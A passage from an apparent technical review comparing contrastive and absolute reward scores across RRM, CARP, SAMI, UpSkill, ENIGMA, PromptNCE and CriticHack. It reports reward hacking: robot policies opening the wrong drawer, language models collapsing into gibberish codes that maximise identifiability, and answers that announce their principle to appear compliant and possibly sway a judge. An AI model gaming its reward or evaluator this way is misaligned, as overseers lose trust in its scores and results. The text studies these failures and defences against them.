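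The lead over RRM is small, and Lu and colleagues report results for the best-performing value of k. With a 2-billion-parameter evaluator, RRM scored higher, 75.5% to 74.5%. Two other groups' tests have now found an overall gain from RRM, but the categories it improves differ. In Lu and colleagues' tests, it improved reasoning and hurt safety, the reverse of Liu and colleagues' results. This may be partly because Lu and colleagues had to adapt RRM to an evaluator that scores one answer at a time.

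The new evaluator had only a slight effect on a chatbot's answers. In best-of-8 selection, the length-controlled win rate rose from 48.3% to 49.9%, and the plain win rate didn't change. The difference was larger in a test with rewritten answers. When two versions had the same content, the ordinary evaluator chose the shorter one 24.6% of the time, while the new evaluator chose it 48.0% of the time, close to chance. When one version drifted slightly off topic, the ordinary evaluator chose the on-topic version 50.0% of the time, no better than chance, and the new evaluator chose it 64.2% of the time.

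### The reward is still absolute

RRM and Mao and colleagues' method both use mismatched questions and answers, but only to train the evaluator. After training, the evaluator is given only the real question, and it either scores a single answer or, in RRM, compares two answers to that question. The reward doesn't depend on how well an answer would suit another question. The same is true of rewards from the evaluator trained with the decoder and of the rewards DISCERN used for its agents.

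Scoring this way takes little compute because it needs no extra questions, and it still gives some credit for good writing. But any output-only bias left after training stays in the score, so a chatbot under strong optimisation can still exploit it. None of these experiments compared the retrained evaluators with a contrastive reward.

### Relevance and correctness

The main objection to mismatched pairs is that an answer taken from a random other question is too easy to reject. If the question is "What is the capital of Australia?" and the borrowed answer is a recipe for soup, an evaluator can reject it without knowing any geography. The released evaluators that Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested could already match most answers to their questions, and two thirds of the pairs Liu and colleagues sampled were easy even for an ordinary evaluator.

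RRM's labels also provide little information about correctness. Suppose people preferred "Canberra" and rejected "Sydney". Of the nine pairs with a winner, only the original ranks "Canberra" above "Sydney". In four of the others, "Sydney" is labelled better than a borrowed answer. Liu and colleagues justify this by assuming that a rejected answer is still acceptable, but that is doubtful when the answer is false.

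The decoder has a similar limitation. It can recover the question about as well from "Sydney" as from "Canberra", and Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their score may reward on-topic but wrong answers. The score can also penalise a proper refusal of a harmful request, because a refusal looks off topic. They therefore switch the extra term off when the preferred answer has a much higher error than the rejected one, which affects about 7% of the training pairs.

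The case for mismatched pairs is that they mainly serve to break the link between artefacts and winning, so the content of the borrowed answer hardly matters. The planted-phrase test showed that this works. But a pair helps only if the evaluator isn't already confident of the right answer. A pair's influence on training is proportional to 1 minus the probability the evaluator assigns to the right answer, so a pair it gets right with 99% confidence counts for a fiftieth as much as one at 50%. The useful pairs are those in which a long, polished answer to another question can still score as high as a short, relevant one, and Liu and colleagues designed their filter to find such pairs.

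The evidence on reasoning is mixed on whether emphasising relevance harms correctness. RRM lowered reasoning accuracy in Liu and colleagues' own test but raised it in the versions by Mao and colleagues and by Lu and colleagues.

When the alternative question is very similar to the original, its answer can test whether an evaluator recognises incorrect answers. For example, an evaluator has to know something about colour to reject "red, green and blue" as an answer to the question about subtractive colours. Such pairs are harder to label automatically, because the answer to a very similar question may also be acceptable for the original. People disagreed with the Contrast Instructions labels nearly a fifth of the time, which may partly reflect this. Borrowed answers also leave out many errors, such as a slip in the middle of a calculation, because those errors aren't the right answer to any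 question likely to be in the dataset. Methods that keep the question fixed and alter the answer, such as DynaCF, can cover those errors more directly.

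## CARP and SAMI: language models trained against alternative critiques and principles

The evaluators in the previous experiments learned from mismatched questions and answers, but they rewarded chatbots without comparing instructions. Two other projects, CARP and SAMI, made that comparison while training the language model itself. CARP is a separate evaluator that matches stories to critiques. SAMI instead scores the language model's answers by the probability the model itself assigns them under different sets of principles.

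### A reward from readers' critiques

Castricato, Havrilla and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Preference Learning for Storytelling via Contrastive Reinforcement Learning*, wanted a language model to write stories that fit a reader's request, such as for a sad story or one rich in visual detail. Their evaluator, CARP, works like CLIP, but matches passages of fiction with critiques instead of images with captions. It was trained on about 1.4 million passage-critique pairs from more than 80,000 stories. During training, each passage's own critique was contrasted with critiques of other stories.

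The policy was a GPT-2 model with 750 million parameters, first trained on simple five-sentence stories about everyday events. It received the first five tokens of a story and wrote up to 60 more. The reward was the cosine similarity CARP computed between the continuation and a sentence stating the desired quality, minus a penalty for moving away from the original model.

CARP had learned by comparing critiques, but this reward used only one, which made it an absolute score. The reward was unreliable. For some criteria the story model exploited it and the model's output collapsed, and for others the model learned nothing. Castricato and colleagues attribute this to CARP giving many middling scores, which make it hard for the training algorithm to tell continuations apart, and to CARP being more sensitive to some criteria than others.

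### Scoring against groups of critiques

To get a clearer signal, they ran a clustering algorithm on the critiques' embeddings. It found 91 clusters but left about half of the critiques unassigned. The researchers read samples from each cluster, labelled the clusters by hand, merged duplicates and discarded unclear ones. For the experiment they chose six well-separated topics: family, music, accidents, religion, imagery and fighting.

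They then retrained CARP with prompt learning, in which a sequence of learned embeddings replaces the written critique for each group. The groups share part of this sequence, and the rest is specific to each group. Training adjusts the embeddings until a softmax over the groups gives each passage shares that reflect how close its real critique is to each group's centre. A thousand examples per group were enough.

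The new reward was the log-likelihood of the desired label:

reward = log( the desired group's share in a softmax over all the groups )

As in any softmax over instructions, a liking for a florid style that is equally strong under all six topics now cancels.

The researchers built a second evaluator that labels the main character's morals as good, neutral or evil. The original critiques didn't cover morals, so the researchers had another language model, GPT-J, write and label about 17,000 short passages based on a collection of moral stories.

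### The human study

Twenty-five people each read 44 generated passages and picked the best-fitting label from either the six topics or the three moral characters. The table shows how often they picked the intended label. GeDi is a rival method that uses a second model to steer the choice of words. GPT-NeoX, a model with 20 billion parameters, received the criterion in its prompt.

| Story model | Topics | Moral character |
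|---|---|---|
| Chance | 17% | 33% |
| GPT-2 with GeDi | 37.1% | 56.1% |
| GPT-NeoX, prompted | 48.9% | 46.0% |
| GPT-2 trained with plain CARP | 53.3% | 50.6% |
| GPT-2 trained with CARP and learned prompts | 61.5% | 67.5% |

The last two rows nearly test an absolute reward against a contrastive one, since they use the same story model and almost the same evaluator. The contrastive reward did better on both measures. But its evaluator had also received extra training, which for moral character covered a subject missing from the original critiques. A run with the retrained evaluator and a reward based on one label's raw score would have separated the two effects. The topics were also a favourable choice, and Castricato and colleagues call their results an upper bound of sorts.

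People in the study chose which label on a list fit best, which is almost what the reward measures. They were not asked whether the stories were any good. One sample written for imagery describes a creature "putrefying everything around it to a damnable criseness". It does well on the test because nobody would mistake it for a story about family or music, but it barely makes sense. The comparison also cannot correct CARP's misunderstandings of particular labels. In early experiments, the model often confused extreme violence with humour. This error is in how CARP matches passages with critiques, so the softmax does not remove it.

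### SAMI: every answer under every set of principles

Developers often want a chatbot to follow a set of written principles, called a constitution. In *Self-Supervised Alignment with Mutual Information Learning to Follow Principles without Preference Labels*, Fränken, Zelikman and colleagues (2024) assume that a pretrained model already has a weak tendency to follow such principles. Their method, SAMI, strengthens that tendency without human ratings, example answers or a reward model.

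First, a language model writes some principles and their opposites. For dialogue, one principle is to give detailed and insightful answers, and its opposite is to give vague ones. Another is to respond to harmful requests with safer suggestions, and its opposite is to answer everything uncensored. Taking one principle from each pair gives four possible constitutions. For each query x, the program draws two of them, and the model being trained writes one answer under each. The program then computes the probability the model gives to each answer under each constitution.

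Let yⱼ be the answer written under constitution cⱼ, and let K be the number of constitutions. SAMI raises the average of two quantities:

contrast over principles = log( p(yⱼ given x, cⱼ) ÷ the average over k of p(yⱼ given x, c_k) )

contrast over responses = log( p(yⱼ given x, cⱼ) ÷ the average over k of p(y_k given x, cⱼ) )

The contrast over principles keeps the answer fixed and changes the constitution. Apart from the constant log K, this contrast is the logarithm of a softmax over instructions, with the answer's log-probability under each instruction as the measure of fit. Its average is a lower bound on the mutual information between constitutions and answers. The contrast over responses keeps the constitution fixed and changes the answer. Fränken and colleagues combine the two contrasts, as CLIP's training did with images and captions, because this gives a more stable estimate.

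Here are some invented log-probabilities for two summaries of the same post:

| | Under "be brief" | Under "be lengthy" |
|---|---|---|
| Short summary | −20 | −22 |
| Long summary | −60 | −57 |

In the contrast over principles, the short summary has a share of 0.88 and the long one 0.95, so each already fits its own constitution best. In the contrast over responses, the long summary's share under "be lengthy" is close to zero, because a longer text almost always has a lower total probability. The loss is therefore largest there, and training strongly pushes up the probability of long answers.

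SAMI's answers to dialogue queries did get longer, and Fränken and colleagues attribute this to the contrast over responses. The bias enters their derivation when they assume that all the sampled answers have the same overall probability across constitutions, which isn't true of answers of different lengths. Without this assumption, they would first have to divide each answer's probability by its overall probability, which would remove the part of the score that depends only on the output.

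### How the training ran

Training had three rounds. In each, the latest model wrote new answers, and the program trained a fresh copy of the original model on them. In the smaller experiments, the rounds had 2, 4 and 6 updates, with 128 queries per update, so the final model was only six updates away from the original.

In the dialogue experiment, SAMI trained Mistral-7B, a pretrained model without instruction training, to follow principles that Claude Opus wrote and the researchers shortened. GPT-4 judged whether the trained or the original model's answers better followed the principles, using 250 queries from a helpfulness dataset and 250 from a harmlessness dataset. After a correction for answer length, the trained model won 66% of the helpfulness comparisons and 77% of the harmlessness ones. For example, when a user asked how to pick a lock, the original model gave instructions, while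 the trained model suggested a locksmith.

The win rates against Mistral-7B-Instruct, which had received ordinary instruction training, were 54% and 57%. With 250 queries, the standard error is about three points, so the first figure is hard to distinguish from a tie. Matching that model after six updates without any labels is still notable.

The second experiment used summaries of Reddit posts, with principles that the summaries should be concise and comprehensive. It added a larger model, Mixtral-8x7B, and compared principles written by Claude Opus with those written by the much weaker Mistral-7B-Instruct.

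| Model trained | Author of the principles | Wins against its original version | Wins against Mistral-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Mistral-7B-Instruct | 71% | 47% |
| Mistral-7B | Claude Opus | 70% | 44% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | Mistral-7B-Instruct | 63% | 65% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | Claude Opus | 62% | 68% |

The source of the principles made little difference, so a weak model can write principles for a stronger one. Summaries became shorter during this training, as the principles required, which suggests that a request for brevity can outweigh the length bias.

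In the third experiment, the researchers trained Llama 3 70B on fifteen varied principles, including writing like a pirate and relying on emojis. They held back five others, including satire, sarcasm and motivational writing. The trained model beat the original 60% of the time on the learned principles and 63% on the held-out ones. When it could reason about the principles before summarising, the rates were 68% and 67%. It had evidently become better at following principles in general, because memorising a style for each learned principle would not have helped with the held-out ones.

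None of these experiments isolates the effect of comparing against alternatives. A model trained only to reproduce its own answers under the good principles might also have improved. SAMI also treats good and bad principles alike. It trains the model to be vague when told to be vague and uncensored when told to be uncensored, and Fränken and colleagues acknowledge that the method could help models learn to follow harmful principles.

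### Answers that name their principles

Some of the published sample answers seem to mention the principles or repeat their wording, a textual counterpart of the written words in images. One principle asks for answers that are "detailed and insightful". Asked how to make a pumpkin pie, the trained model introduced its answer as "a detailed and insightful recipe" but gave much the same recipe as the original model, with no more detail. Asked for pranks with a pen, it began its refusal of harmful ones with "As per the constitution".

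Fränken and colleagues don't comment on these phrases, and a few samples can't show how common they are. But the objective would reward them. Language models tend to repeat words from their prompts, so "detailed and insightful" is far more probable under a constitution that contains those words than under one that calls for vagueness. A model can therefore make its answer identifiable just by announcing the principle. Doing so might also lead GPT-4 to favor the answer, since GPT-4 was given the same principles when it compared the answers.

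### Why gibberish can score well

Fränken and colleagues warn that training too long on this objective makes the model forget what it knew and produce "gibberish". In SAMI, the same network writes the answers and supplies the probabilities used to score them, so training can raise the score by changing those probabilities instead of the answers. An evaluator like CARP avoids this problem because it stays fixed while the story model learns.

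Suppose the model learned to write "blorp" under one constitution and "zind" under the other. Each word would be very probable under its own constitution and very improbable under the other, so both contrasts would reach their maximum even though neither word means anything. A sentence's general plausibility as English raises its probability under every constitution, so the contrast over principles cancels it out, just as general picture quality cancelled out in TextNorm.

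Training can start to move in this direction even when all the training answers are sensible, because both contrasts depend only on ratios of probabilities. Suppose an answer has a log-probability of −20 under its own constitution and −22 under the other. If these fall to −40 and −60, the answer's share in the contrast over principles rises from 0.88 to almost 1, although the model is now nearly 500 million times less likely to write it. The lost probability goes to other texts, and the objective doesn't require them to make sense. In the next round, the model writes its answers from this altered distribution, and the next copy learns from them. The result resembles the hidden code in CycleGAN's maps, where the network that wrote the code and the one that read it were trained together.

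The researchers guard against this by making only a small number of updates. They left out the usual penalty for moving away from the original model because it complicated the algorithm and didn't help in early tests.

### UpSkill: high scores with almost no right answers

Later experiments measured the problem. Shah, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UpSkill*, wanted a model to make several different attempts at a maths problem, so that at least one would be right. They put a label such as "Strategy 3" in front of the question and rewarded the model when its answer revealed which of five strategies it had been given. The reward adds up, over all the tokens in the answer,

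log( p(token given this strategy) ÷ the average of p(token) over all five strategies )

The softmax for a whole answer limits the reward to log 5, but here each token can add as much as log 5, because the comparison starts afresh at every token with the five strategies weighted equally. An answer can therefore keep earning reward by staying unusual, even after its strategy is obvious.

They trained three models on 2,000 school maths problems and tested them on 500 others. The table shows how often at least one of five attempts was right, with the best settings they found for each type of training that included the correctness reward. The penalty in the last column is for moving away from the original model.

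| Model | Before training | Reward for correct answers | Correct answers and identifiability | Identifiability only | Identifiability with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 86.0% | 89.8% | 93.0% | 91.2% | 90.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90.4% | 93.2% | 94.0% | 91.2% | 92.8% |
| R1-distilled Qwen 1.5B | 70.4% | 75.6% | 60.6% | 62.0% | 71.2% |

Qwen clearly benefited, and it improved even without being told which answers were right. Its accuracy on a single attempt also rose, from 53.4% to 61.6%, so more varied attempts can't fully explain the improvement. The smallest model got worse, and for Llama, adding identifiability to correctness gained four problems out of 500.

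These results exclude the runs that collapsed. Shah and colleagues report that a common cause of collapse was a set of distinct "gibberish" modes, one per strategy. The identifiability score can miss a collapse. Two of the Llama runs had the same reward and differed only in learning rate. In the last 100 training steps, their identifiability scores were almost the same, 6.33 and 6.35, but one run answered 67.3% of its training problems correctly and the other 1.0%. The second run collapsed even though it was rewarded directly for correct answers.

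In the runs that worked, some strategies changed the language of the answer rather than the way the model solved the problem. One Qwen model answered in Spanish under one strategy, in Chinese under another and in programming syntax under a third. These strategies are easy to tell apart but aren't useful alternatives, like the robot skills that differed only in pose.

Shah and colleagues also prove that more mutual information means a better chance of at least one right answer. Their proof assumes, among other things, that the average of the five strategies equals the original model. This rules out gibberish, because the model can then make its strategies identifiable only by dividing up answers it would have given anyway, and the original model rarely writes nonsense. The penalty in the table loosely enforces this condition. With it, the smallest model gained 0.8 points instead of losing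 8.4, so anchoring to the original model can help, even though it did not in SAMI's early tests.

The comparison can also be kept out of the reward. *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* (Liao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, whose labels decide which answer the model should favour. The method computes log( p(answer given prompt) ÷ p(answer) ) for both answers, which discounts stock phrases that are probable after any prompt. The difference between the two values only sets the margin by which the model must favour the better answer. The margin is small when the better answer is clearly more specific to the prompt and large otherwise. An identifiable but meaningless answer gains nothing from this unless someone has labelled it the better one.

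### ENIGMA: similar scores, opposite results

The choice of alternatives can decide whether such training helps. *ENIGMA* (Seneque, Ho and colleagues, 2025) added a loss like SAMI's to reinforcement learning on Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model. The principles were the editorial policies of the Australian Broadcasting Corporation, where the researchers work. The main reward was for putting the reasoning and the answer between the right tags, whether or not the answer was correct. A small extra reward went to answers that revealed their principle, and a penalty limited how far the model's internal representations could drift.

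The researchers prepared two sets of opposing principles and trained one model with each. The first set consisted largely of simple negations that shared many words with the originals. A test before training showed that the model distinguished these poorly from the real principles, so the researchers had the opposites rewritten to describe different procedures. With this second set, the gap between real and opposing principles on the test grew from 2.4 to 6.4.

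GPQA is a multiple-choice science test where random guessing would score 25%. TruthfulQA consists of questions that invite common misconceptions, and the version used here compares the wording of each answer with lists of true and false answers.

| Training | GPQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.6% | 38.1% |
| Format reward only | 14.1% | 36.1% |
| Format reward and random noise | 18.3% | 33.9% |
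| ENIGMA, first set of opposites | 23.7% | 24.0% |
| ENIGMA, rewritten opposites | 20.5% | 50.2% |

The TruthfulQA score fell by 14.1 points with the first set and rose by 12.1 with the second. Yet at the end of training, the two models' principles could be identified from their answers about equally well. The lower bound on mutual information was slightly higher for the first, less truthful model, at 0.102 compared with 0.094 for the second, out of a possible 1.10.

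The alternatives in the first set were near ones, at least in wording. Near alternatives helped TextNorm, but they help only when the evaluator can tell them apart, and a model with a billion parameters may pick up on superficial cues instead. Seneque and colleagues likewise think the first model learned surface correlations. They measure how well the principle can be recovered from the answer and how well the answer can be recovered from the principle, and they suggest that a wide gap between the two is a warning sign. In their results, however, the gap was wider for the more truthful model (0.140 against 0.102).

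These results come from single runs of a small model, and the benchmarks favor some kinds of answer. TruthfulQA counts "I have no comment" as correct, and the more truthful model gave that reply when asked what happens to people who eat watermelon seeds, so part of its gain may come from such refusals. All the GPQA scores are below the guessing rate, and random noise alone added more than four points, so the gains there may come more from better formatting than from better reasoning.

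### How well language models estimate these scores

Such methods also depend on the model's probabilities being informative. Woodrow and Piech (2026), in *PromptNCE*, tested whether a language model can estimate pointwise mutual information, the quantity behind CLIP's score, when asked for probabilities. In a word-association experiment, for example, 94% of people answered "push" to the cue "shove", but "push" made up only 0.05% of all answers. The pointwise mutual information is log(0.94 ÷ 0.0005), or about 7.5.

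They used three datasets in which people's answers supply the true values: the word associations, Reddit comments labelled with 28 emotions, and pairs of sentences labelled by whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The table gives the rank correlation between the true values and estimates from Claude Sonnet 4, where 1 is a perfect ranking.

| Method | Word associations | Emotions | Sentence pairs |
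|---|---|---|---|
| Share among listed labels | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.78 |
| The same, corrected for how common the label is | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.78 |
| PromptNCE | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.78 |

In the first method, the model divides 100% among a few candidate labels, much like a softmax over instructions. This did badly on two of the datasets because a label's score depended mostly on how common the label was overall. Dividing each score by a separate estimate of that frequency made the rankings much better.

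This weakness may matter less for reinforcement learning than the low correlations suggest. The benchmark ranks pairs with many different labels, but misestimating how common an instruction is doesn't change the order of a policy's answers to that instruction.

Errors about particular pairs are a greater concern. When Woodrow and Piech asked for the same 50 word-association probabilities ten times, the rankings correlated at 0.86 with one another but only at about 0.43 with the truth. Averaging repeated answers would therefore remove little of the error, and a policy trained on such scores could learn to exploit it.

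PromptNCE adds an "other" option to the list of candidate labels, for cases where the right label may not be among them. In a trial with 100 programming students, the researchers used it to test whether a written summary of a student's understanding could be used to identify that student's code in a set of programs. PromptNCE scored an expert's summary above a generic one in 88.0% of comparisons, against 80.7% without the extra option. A method that read token probabilities directly from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model favoured the expert's summary in only 27.3%, well below chance.

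An "other" option might also help against gibberish. When the listed principles are the only choices, a meaningless answer that fits one of them slightly better than the rest can receive a large share of the probability. A fixed evaluator with the extra option could assign most of the probability to "other" and give that answer almost no reward. In SAMI the option would offer less protection, because the model could learn to recognise its own code. Woodrow and Piech used their scores only to evaluate text, so how well the option would work in training is unknown.

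## CriticHack: a robot reward tested with the instruction changed

Hardly any earlier experiments with agents compared a contrastive score with an absolute one. In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for robots. They trained robot policies on an absolute score, recorded what the policies did, and scored the recordings again with only the instruction changed. On these recordings, the contrastive score did worse than the absolute one and usually ranked a robot that had opened the wrong drawer above one that had opened the right drawer.

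### Tasks, evaluators and training

In the main task, a simulated robot arm must open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 mm. The upper drawer is already partly open. If the arm fails the task and pulls the upper drawer more than 20 mm further out, the attempt counts as a wrong-object failure. In a second task, the arm must place a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a blue or slightly different red cube nearby as a decoy.

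The main evaluator was Robometer (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, *Robometer*, 2026), which was trained on more than a million recordings of robots and people handling objects. It received eight frames from each attempt along with the instruction, and the reward was its estimate of the probability that the task had succeeded by the last frame. Some training runs instead used RoboReward-8B (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, *RoboReward*, 2026), which grades progress from 1 to 5. Both evaluators give absolute scores, and both stayed fixed during training.

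The policies were diffusion models, which turn random noise into short sequences of arm movements. Each training run used PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, over 5,040 attempts. Control runs used the same training but took their reward from the simulator, which measured how far the middle drawer had opened. The simulator's record of positions and contacts also determined true success, and neither evaluator had access to it.

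Before this training, the policy opened the middle drawer in 17.2% of attempts and had a wrong-object failure in 14.1%. The table shows the change in percentage points after training, measured on 512 fixed test attempts per policy.

| Reward | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Simulator's measurement | +13.9 | +1.6 |

With the simulator's reward, the change in wrong-object failures was too small to distinguish from zero. The learned rewards produced real progress and reward hacking at the same time, so a developer who watched only the success rate would have missed the hacking.

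The effect carried over to a real robot arm without further training. In 120 trials per condition, wrong-object failures rose from 8.3% before training to 24.2% with Robometer and 10.0% with the simulator's reward. Success rose from 10.8% to 17.5% with Robometer and 20.0% with the simulator's reward.

Hacking was more severe in some simulated runs where the policy could choose only among 24 fixed noise sequences. In one, wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 out of 64 attempts, while successes fell from 12 to 4. Wrong-object failures clearly increased in 11 of these 20 runs. The evaluator was either Robometer or LIV, which measures image-text similarity as CLIP does.

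### Why success and failure rose together

On the untrained policy's attempts, Robometer gave successes an average score of .64 and wrong-object failures an average of .61. The average over all attempts was only .32, because most attempts achieved little and scored low.

Luo and colleagues explain the result with a standard formula for reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the initial policy. The best policy under that penalty gives each possible attempt a probability proportional to

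its initial probability × exp(reward ÷ β)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. When β is large, so that optimisation is gentle, a type of outcome becomes more frequent exactly when its average reward is above the overall average. Successes and wrong-object failures were both far above .32, so training replaced low-scoring failures with both. This can happen even when successes score higher than wrong-object failures.

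The usual measure of an evaluator's accuracy also missed the problem. AUROC, which the TextNorm experiments used for images, is here the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. Robometer's AUROC on the untrained policy's attempts was .850, which looks good. But only 72 of the 424 failures involved the wrong drawer. Against those the AUROC was .539, barely better than chance, and against the other failures it was .914. Weighting the two figures by the number of failures gives

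0.17 × .539 + 0.83 × .914 = .85

The easy failures therefore hid the difficult ones.

The formula can also predict hacking before training. In the stacking task, the untrained policy chose a cube mainly by its position, so the relevant comparison was between stacking the decoy and stacking the correct cube. The researchers predicted that Robometer would increase wrong stacks in only one of three arrangements of the cubes. Wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69% of attempts in that arrangement and disappeared in the other two.

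### The same recordings under different instructions

The instruction test used 3,584 recorded attempts at the drawer task. They came from the untrained policy, three policies trained on Robometer and three trained on the simulator's measurement. Luo and colleagues had Robometer score the same frames under four instructions. The table gives the average scores, with the difference score in the last row. The AUROC column compares successes with wrong-object failures only.

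| Instruction | Opened the middle drawer (success) | Opened the upper drawer (wrong-object failure) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Open the middle drawer" (the real one) | .679 | .619 | .583 |
| "Open the top drawer" | .747 | .602 | .698 |
| "Open the bottom drawer" | .761 | .641 | .673 |
| "Pick up the cup" | .012 | .017 | not given |
| Middle minus top | −.068 | +.017 | .191 |

The unrelated instruction brought every score close to zero, so Robometer does respond to the kind of task, but it does not respond correctly to which drawer the instruction names. When the instruction was changed to "open the top drawer", scores should have risen for attempts that opened the top drawer and fallen for the others. Instead, scores for attempts that opened the middle drawer rose from .679 to .747, and scores for those that opened the top drawer fell slightly, from .619 to .602.

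Subtracting the score under the wrong drawer's name then gives

- successes: .679 − .747 = −.068
- wrong-object failures: .619 − .602 = +.017

On average, the difference score is higher for the failures. Its AUROC is .191, so a success outranks a wrong-object failure in only about 19% of pairs, compared with 58% under the absolute score. A softmax over these two instructions would give the same ranking.

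The four-part split of a score shows where the absolute score's small advantage came from. Averaged over the two instructions, attempts that opened the middle drawer scored .713 and attempts that opened the upper one scored .611. This lead of about .10 comes from the output-only part of the score, which does not depend on which drawer the instruction names. It may exist because a closed drawer coming open is a more visible change than a partly open one moving further. Under the real instruction the lead was only .06, so the interaction between instruction and attempt reduced it by about .04. Subtraction cancelled the output-only part, which happened to favour the right attempts, and left the interaction, which favoured the wrong ones.

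### Why the reversed score is not a usable signal

The difference score's AUROC of .191 is far below the chance level of .5, so the score contains information, and reversing its sign would raise the AUROC to .809. But a developer would need recordings with known outcomes to find out that the sign should be reversed.

The reversal may also be specific to these drawers. The reversed score rewards a robot for matching "open the top drawer" better than it matches its actual instruction, which makes no sense as a general rule. In the stacking task with a blue decoy, Robometer's scores depended more on which cube the robot had stacked than on its position. A reversed score would presumably penalise correct stacks in that task, but this is a guess because Luo and colleagues did not repeat the instruction test on stacking.

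A different alternative instruction would not have helped much. Subtracting the scores under "pick up the cup" leaves .667 for successes and .602 for wrong-object failures, almost the same gap as before. Subtracting the scores under the bottom-drawer instruction leaves −.082 for successes and −.022 for failures, so the failures again score higher.

Near alternatives improved the image scores in TextNorm, where the evaluators' scores at least weakly reflected how many objects a picture showed. Comparison can only bring out a distinction that the evaluator already makes. Robometer's scores changed slightly depending on which drawer the instruction named, but these changes were unrelated to the right answer, and subtraction left nothing else in the scores.

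The evidence for this comes from one evaluator and one drawer task. RoboReward-8B has a similar fault. Under "open the top drawer", it gave an average of 4.91 out of 5 to attempts that opened the middle drawer and 4.83 to those that opened the top one. The researchers report no difference score for it. The drawers also differ mainly in position, and vision-language models are known to struggle with spatial descriptions. A contrastive score might do better where objects differ in colour.

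No one trained a policy on the difference score either. By the formula above, such training would probably make successes rarer, because their average score is well below that of wrong-object failures and most likely below the overall average too. The result could differ, though, because the formula describes gentle optimisation and training can produce behaviour that isn't in the recordings.

Policies can also overlook the object named in the instruction. *InstructMove* (2026) kept 100 scenes fixed and changed only the instruction given to π0.5, a general-purpose robot policy. When the instruction named an object that wasn't there, the robot still reached for something in 99% of scenes and lifted something in 66%.

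### Changing the picture instead of the instruction

Luo and colleagues found a way to stop the hacking without retraining Robometer. After each attempt, a program loads the simulator's stored states, returns every object the instruction doesn't name to its starting position, and renders the eight frames again. Robometer then scores the new frames under the real instruction. If the robot opened only the upper drawer, which the instruction didn't name, the new frames show no drawer moving.

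On the untrained policy's attempts, this reward averaged .19 for wrong-object failures, below its overall average of .27. The formula therefore predicted no increase in these failures, and training confirmed it. Success rose by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by 1.9, about the same as with the simulator's own measurement. In the stacking arrangement where Robometer had failed, success rose from 19% to 82% and wrong stacks disappeared. Rendering the frames again without moving anything back did not help, so the improvement came from the reset.

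The method works because the program already encodes which objects the instruction names, so it supplies the distinction that Robometer lacks. The method also needs a simulator during training, but the resulting policies worked on the real robot, with wrong-object failures in 10.8% of trials.

A simpler rule withheld the reward whenever an object not named in the instruction moved by more than 1 mm. Nearly all successful attempts nudged another drawer, and training on this rule cut successes from 88 to 25 out of 512.

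### Training on the right action with the wrong object

For training evaluators, the researchers recommend examples in which a robot performs the requested action on another object in the same scene. Robometer's training already included mismatched instructions, but these were easier to detect. Liang and colleagues drew two recordings with different instructions, kept one of the instructions, and set the target progress to zero for the recording that didn't match it. The recordings could come from anywhere in the dataset, so they would usually show different scenes. An evaluator can reject most such mismatches without working out which of several similar objects the instruction names. The answers that RRM borrowed from other questions were similarly easy to reject. Training on such easy mismatches is consistent with the near-zero scores under "pick up the cup".

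RoboReward's training data came closer. Lee and colleagues kept each successful recording and had language models write new instructions that the recording would fail or only partly satisfy. A version with 4 billion parameters had an average error of 1.450 on a five-point scale when trained without artificial failures, 1.075 when trained with the new instructions, and 0.845 when the training data also included recordings cut short.

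But much of that test uses examples made the same way as the training data. On recordings of real robot failures, the error hardly changed, at .797, .813 and .806. The prompt for writing the instructions also ruled out some of the most useful near alternatives. For the two highest partial scores, the new instruction had to keep the same main object, so "cabinet" could not become "upper cabinet door", for example. Instructions about a different object could still appear with lower scores, but training on them evidently did not enable RoboReward-8B to distinguish the drawers.

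*Robo-Dopamine 2.0* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used training examples much like those that *CRITICHACK* recommends. The researchers edited successful recordings so that the robot handled the wrong object, or so that another object replaced the target, and trained their evaluator to score these edited recordings as negative progress. A robot trained with the evaluator succeeded in 71 of 80 real insertion attempts. This result does not isolate the effect of the wrong-object examples, because the training also included failed grasps and objects the robot never released, and the evaluator had a record of earlier frames.

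Experiments with Robometer itself also provide indirect evidence. Thiruvenkadam, Patel and Bharadhwaj (2026), in *The Right Kind of Wrong*, fine-tuned it on five or ten recordings per task, most of them failures. They then used it with a human's judgement of success to train a robot on three real tasks. Average success was 40% with the original Robometer and between 60% and 73% with the fine-tuned versions, depending on where the failures came from. In a cup-stacking task, the original rated progress at about half before any cup moved, apparently because some cups were already stacked, and training with it cut success from 45% to 5%.

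A few well-chosen failures can therefore correct some of Robometer's faults. But the simulated failures in that study were errors such as missing the grip, letting go too early or stopping halfway, and none involved the wrong object. No one has tested whether wrong-object examples would train Robometer to distinguish the drawers, though rescoring the same recordings under each drawer's name would be an easy way to find out.
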